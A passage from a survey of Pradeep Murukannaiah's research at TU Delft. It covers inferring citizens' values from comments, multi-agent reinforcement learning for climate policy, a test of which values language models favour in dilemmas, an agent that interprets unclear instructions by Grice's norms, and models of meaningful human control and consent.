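| Self-determination | 30 | 40 | not relevant | not relevant | 70 | 70 |

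The method gives priority to her stated reason. It assumes that the four values ranked above self-determination had nothing to do with her support for action by residents, and removes those 40 points from each of them. Self-determination moves from last place to first. Leadership and cooperation remain tied, but if another of her comments had mentioned only one of them, the method would have ranked that one higher. Another rule applies when citizens give different reasons for different options. If someone supports the municipality for its leadership and the residents for their self-determination, the method stops counting each value towards the other option.

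Liscio and colleagues based this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced a choice, it should therefore appear in the explanation. The method is weakest where it draws conclusions from the values people don't mention. The citizen in the example may also have thought that action by residents would be cheap, but not bothered to write it down. People may also choose by intuition and find reasons afterwards, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued about moral judgement. Liscio and colleagues replied that they wanted to support public deliberation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That is a fair answer for a council that must justify its policy to residents, but it means the rankings describe the reasons people give, which may differ from the reasons they chose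 as they did.

To test the rankings, two evaluators read citizens' choices and comments and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Three things make this result weaker than it sounds:

- Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the method based on choices put it first, or joint first, for every citizen. Almost any method that took account of individuals would have improved on that.
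- Simply counting how often a citizen's comments mentioned each value worked nearly as well as the combined method. The comments produced most of the gain, and the choices added little.
- The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 pairs that both of them judged, or 45%. They had also read the comments, which may have led them towards the same answers as the methods that used comments.

Liscio and colleagues then looked for a way to use people's time well when a program, rather than an annotator, labels the comments. They trained a Dutch language model to recognise the five values, with moderate accuracy (an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect). They proposed starting with the citizens whose choices and comments gave the most different rankings, asking them whether the model had labelled their comments correctly, and retraining it on their answers.

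This worked no better than picking citizens at random, either for the model's accuracy or for the rankings. The strategy tended to select people who had written little, because a short comment leaves most values tied, and a ranking with many ties differs greatly from the full ranking based on choices. Large gaps were also common. On a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 20 (opposite rankings), the average citizen's two rankings were 8 apart, so a large gap may not have been a useful sign of a misunderstanding. As in the earlier test of Platys, the researchers simulated the answers with existing labels, and no citizen had the chance to correct the program.

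## Climate decisions, language models and human control of AI, 2021–2026

TU Delft promoted Murukannaiah to associate professor some time between October 2024 and July 2026. He is one of two coordinators of the university's master's programme in data science and AI technology, which he helped design from 2021 to 2023.

Since September 2021, Murukannaiah has co-directed the Hippo lab with Jazmin Zatarain Salazar, who works on policy analysis at Delft. It is one of the university's 24 AI labs and is funded until December 2026. One of the lab's aims is to build subjective ideas of ethics and fairness into algorithms, according to TU Delft's *Hippo DAI Lab* page. In his CV, he says he works on climate change because it brings together his research on language, deliberation and decisions, because it is urgent, and because he had strong collaborators in the field.

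### Choosing when no option is best

Climate policy is a problem of multi-objective decision making, which means choosing when several goals conflict and no option is best on all of them. Suppose a government has five policies to choose from, with these invented results:

| Policy | Warming (°C) | Yearly output (trillion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100 |
| B | 2.5 | 112 |
| C | 3.0 | 110 |
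| D | 3.5 | 115 |
| E | 4.0 | 130 |

Policy B gives less warming and more output than C, so nobody with these two goals should choose C. The other four policies form the Pareto set, meaning that no option is better than any of them on one goal without being worse on another.

The government could choose a policy by putting a price on warming. At 20 trillion dollars per degree, B has the best total (112 − 50 = 62), and at 10 trillion, E does (130 − 40 = 90). Policy D doesn't have the best total at any price, although it is in the Pareto set and some people might prefer it.

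Real problems are much larger. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues reviewed ways of helping people choose from a solution set. A problem with five goals can have hundreds of options, while the people in charge usually want only one. One of their examples is the Nile, where Egypt and Sudan need water that Ethiopia's new dam could hold back. Each option is a schedule of monthly releases from four reservoirs over 20 years.

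Deciding in advance how much each goal counts would shorten the list of options, but people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice. Combining the goals into a single score also hides what people would give up with each option. Osika and colleagues found no standard procedure for exploring the options. Charts become cluttered, and showing many goals in two or three dimensions distorts the distances between options. Other methods group similar options or look for simple rules that separate good options from bad ones.

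In his vision document, Murukannaiah writes that most methods in this field start with precisely defined goals and stop once they have produced a set of options. He wants to derive the goals from values that people express in writing, and then explain the options to the people affected. Zuzanna Osika, whose doctorate he supervises, works on these explanations.

### Twelve regions and 22 climate policies

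Governments estimate the costs of climate policy partly with integrated assessment models, which link a model of the economy to a model of the climate. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Biswas, Osika and colleagues objected that these models can include several goals or several decision makers, but not both; their own model, JUSTICE, can include both.

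JUSTICE divides the world into 12 regions, each with its own software agent. In every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent decides what share of its region's emissions to cut and what share of its output to invest. The model then calculates the effects:

1. Each region produces output and emissions. If it cuts 60%, the remaining 40% of its fossil-fuel emissions enter the atmosphere, along with emissions from land use.
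2. A climate model called FAIR converts the world's emissions into a global temperature, from which JUSTICE estimates each region's temperature.
3. Warming destroys part of each region's output.
4. The region pays for its cuts. One part of the cost grows with the square of the share cut and another with its fifth power, so deep cuts are far more expensive than shallow ones.

The region's net output is what remains after the damage and the cost of the cuts.

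The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. All 12 receive the same two rewards, which are the world's total net output and 1 divided by the global temperature rise. The researchers trained the agents with 100 different weightings of these rewards and kept the 22 policies that no other policy beat.

Weighting has the same drawback as putting a price on warming, so the method may miss compromises like policy D, a limitation that Biswas and colleagues acknowledged. They knew of no other algorithm that suited their model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the 22 policies as an approximation to the full set.

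The researchers compared three of their policies with the policy produced by RICE50+, an established model that also supplied the economic equations for JUSTICE. Their compromise policy did slightly better than the RICE50+ policy on both average temperature and total output. It cuts emissions early, while the RICE50+ policy delays cuts, and its yearly output is eventually hundreds of trillions of dollars higher.

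However, RICE50+ projected much lower temperatures in the later centuries, when warming under the compromise policy reaches about 3.5 °C. Biswas and colleagues attributed this to the simpler climate model in RICE50+. If they are right, the comparison reflects differences between climate models as well as between policies, so the compromise policy's small advantage is weak evidence that it is better.

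The temperature reward also changes less at higher temperatures. Reducing the rise from 1.5 to 1.25 °C adds 0.13 to the yearly reward, but reducing it from 3.5 to 3.25 °C adds only 0.02. The agents therefore have little reason to prevent extreme heat, apart from avoiding lost output.

The agents did not pursue fairness, the paper's main theme. The researchers measured it afterwards with the Gini index, which is 0 when all regions emit the same amount and approaches 1 when one region emits everything. The compromise policy had the most equal emissions on average. Under RICE50+, the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100. Inequality was highest under the policy that put the climate first, possibly because it required developing countries to limit emissions while their economies still needed to grow.

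Equal emissions are a poor measure of fairness. The index counts each region once, whatever its population, and leaves out who caused past warming and who suffers most from it. The output reward adds up dollars, so a loss to a poor region counts the same as an equal loss to a rich one. Biswas and colleagues claim in their abstract to identify equitable policies, but they describe their results more accurately in the discussion, where they write that fair policy design needs separate goals for equity and that they are making no policy recommendations.

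The researchers hope that countries will use JUSTICE in climate negotiations, with each agent representing a country or coalition. The shared rewards are an obstacle because they prevent one agent from gaining at another's expense, and much of the difficulty of real negotiations comes from that possibility. They listed individual rewards, bargaining between agents and tests with real negotiators as future work.

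### How language models choose between values

JUSTICE leaves the final choice to people, who can ask a language model to choose for them. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh tested which values 20 language models favoured when choosing between two defensible options. They used four conflicts from a book by Rushworth Kidder on ethical decisions: truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, and justice against mercy.

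Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote the 1,730 dilemmas. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess, which counts as truth, or keep his secret, which counts as loyalty.

The researchers presented each dilemma to each model in four ways, varying the order of the options and the form of the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, made the same choice all four times in 82.7% of the dilemmas, compared with 68.7% for GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues then dropped the nine least consistent models and counted only the dilemmas on which a model's four answers agreed.

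The remaining models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of these cases, the long term over the short term in 84%, and the community over the individual in 72%. The paper is inconsistent on the fourth conflict, reporting 68% for mercy in its results section but for justice in its summary.

The preference for truth may partly reflect how the dilemmas were written. The "truthful" woman in the example tells her sister-in-law nothing, and a loyal sister might also urge her brother to confess. Yuan and colleagues removed dilemmas that were in the wrong format or whose explanation left out one of the two values, but they did not report asking people whether the options represented those values well.

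Yuan and colleagues also tested whether consequences affected a model's choice, by adding a bad outcome to the option it had chosen and a good outcome to the other. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B changed in 31.9%. They concluded that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that duties matter more than outcomes. But a model might keep its answer because the added sentences have little influence on it, so the test is better evidence that its choices are stable than that it follows a moral theory.

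The last test was whether users could change a model's priorities. When the prompt stated the opposite priority, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in 83.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 71.0%. When the prompt only gave examples of choices that followed that priority, no model switched in more than 44.1% of cases. This matters for Murukannaiah's research on value inference because people cannot always state their values, so an agent may have to learn them from choices. Newer models have since overtaken all 20, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

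### Following unclear instructions

In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025), Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh built an agent that treats unclear instructions as violations of conversational norms. The norms come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give enough information, tell the truth, stay relevant and avoid ambiguity.

The agent, which runs on GPT-4, helps a person collect gems from behind locked doors on a grid. It first checks whether an instruction breaks one of Grice's norms. If a detail is missing, it works it out from the grid and the person's likely goal. If the instruction is impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous, it asks what the person meant and suggests alternatives. In one example, a person asked for "the red keys" when there were three on the grid and two red doors blocked the way to a gem. The agent fetched the two nearest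 keys, while a version without the norms fetched only one.

Saad and colleagues tested both versions on 55 prepared instructions, 35 of them unclear.

| Measure | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.27% | 74.73% |
| Relevance of the response | 96.36% | 76.36% |
| Clarity of the response | 96.82% | 80.91% |
| Correct alternatives when asking | 97.74% | 90.74% |
| Average length in characters | 228 | 401 |

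All the differences were significant except the one for correct alternatives (p = 0.064). The agent classified 52 of the 55 instructions correctly and mistook three clear instructions for incomplete ones.

The gain in correct actions is large, but Grice's norms may not explain all of it. The version with norms also had to write out its reasoning about what was wrong with the instruction before responding, and this step might have helped regardless of the norms. A fairer comparison would have given the other version a similar step. Saad, the first author, scored the answers himself, including their relevance and clarity. The researchers found that the prompt took a lot of manual work and would need adjusting for each new task.

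### Reflection and consent

In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023), Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah considered how people could keep control of systems that adapt over time. They warned that continuing to replace people with machines could lead to severe human rights violations and endanger democracies.

They adopted an existing philosophical account of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. A system must respond to people's moral reasons as circumstances change, and people must understand its behaviour in moral terms. People may stop understanding an agent that adapts on its own. If they supervise it alone, they may also be unable to keep up, for instance when it checks thousands of records a second for fraud. The chapter proposes that people and agents reflect together on whether the system still serves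 people's values.

Jonker and colleagues organised this reflection as a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, which engineers already use for self-managing software. They added wide reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories until these fit together. The agent can calculate measures of fairness and raise an alarm, but a person must approve any change to the system.

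Their example is an imaginary negotiation assistant. Its user wants a fair deal with a poorer opponent, and she decides that fairness means giving more to the person in greater need. The assistant marks the possible deals that fit this principle and helps her bid. It then detects that the opponent has rejected an offer in his own favour and seems to want equal gains. The user talks to him and realises she has hurt his pride. She adds a paid side job to the deal, so he receives more but gives something in return, which satisfies both ideas of fairness.

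In the negotiation example, the assistant makes one useful observation and the user does the rest. This fits the chapter's argument, but a negotiation leaves time for conversation. With the fraud program, people would depend on the agent to notice most of the problems, including those with its own behaviour. A driver who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car would have no time to reflect with it. Jonker and colleagues mention the fraud and driving cases as difficulties for human supervision, but they develop only the negotiation example and present no experiment.

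People also control AI agents by giving or refusing consent. Singh argued in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) that understanding consent could help agents act responsibly when their decisions affect others. In *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (2025), Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, including Murukannaiah, developed a formal model that an agent could use to work out when it needs permission and from whom.

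In this model, consent is an action that lets someone break, for a stated purpose and under agreed conditions, a norm that protects what belongs to another person. A car's owner might let a friend borrow it to move house but forbid parking it in a dangerous street. The model has four requirements:

- The owner must do something to give consent, since a private willingness is not enough.
- Consent covers only the agreed person, action, purpose and norms.
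- The person who receives it must be able to carry out the action.
- It does not lapse merely because time passes. A parent who lends a child the car and then falls asleep has still consented, although the two could have agreed on a time limit.

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Facebook's tagging feature, which allegedly stored data about people's faces without their consent. Under Illinois law, people have rights over such data. An agent using the model would therefore need permission from the person in a photo, even if the uploader had agreed.

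For simplicity, the model assumes that everything has one owner, so it doesn't cover cases such as the party photo in Murukannaiah's dissertation, where Alice and Bob both have a claim. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, left shared resources to future work, as well as testing the model against people's intuitions about consent.

### Murukannaiah's own statements

The warnings about democracy and human rights come from the chapter Murukannaiah wrote with Jonker and Cavalcante Siebert. His solo writing is milder and mostly describes his research. In his CV, he endorses hybrid intelligence's aim of supporting people rather than replacing them. The CV also lists a talk he gave in April 2024 on the value alignment of language models, at an Amsterdam workshop about their effects on media and democracy. His CV, vision document and home page contain nothing about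 extinction risk, pausing AI development or regulating AI.

In the vision document, Murukannaiah writes that he has studied models of goals, requirements and values, which come from different fields but are all meant to answer one question: "what does a user want?" This describes his early work on phones well, because a designer could ask the owner. It fits the climate research less well, because twelve regions want different things. And if people often form their preferences only when they see the options, as Osika and colleagues suggest, the question may have no answer until someone shows them those options.
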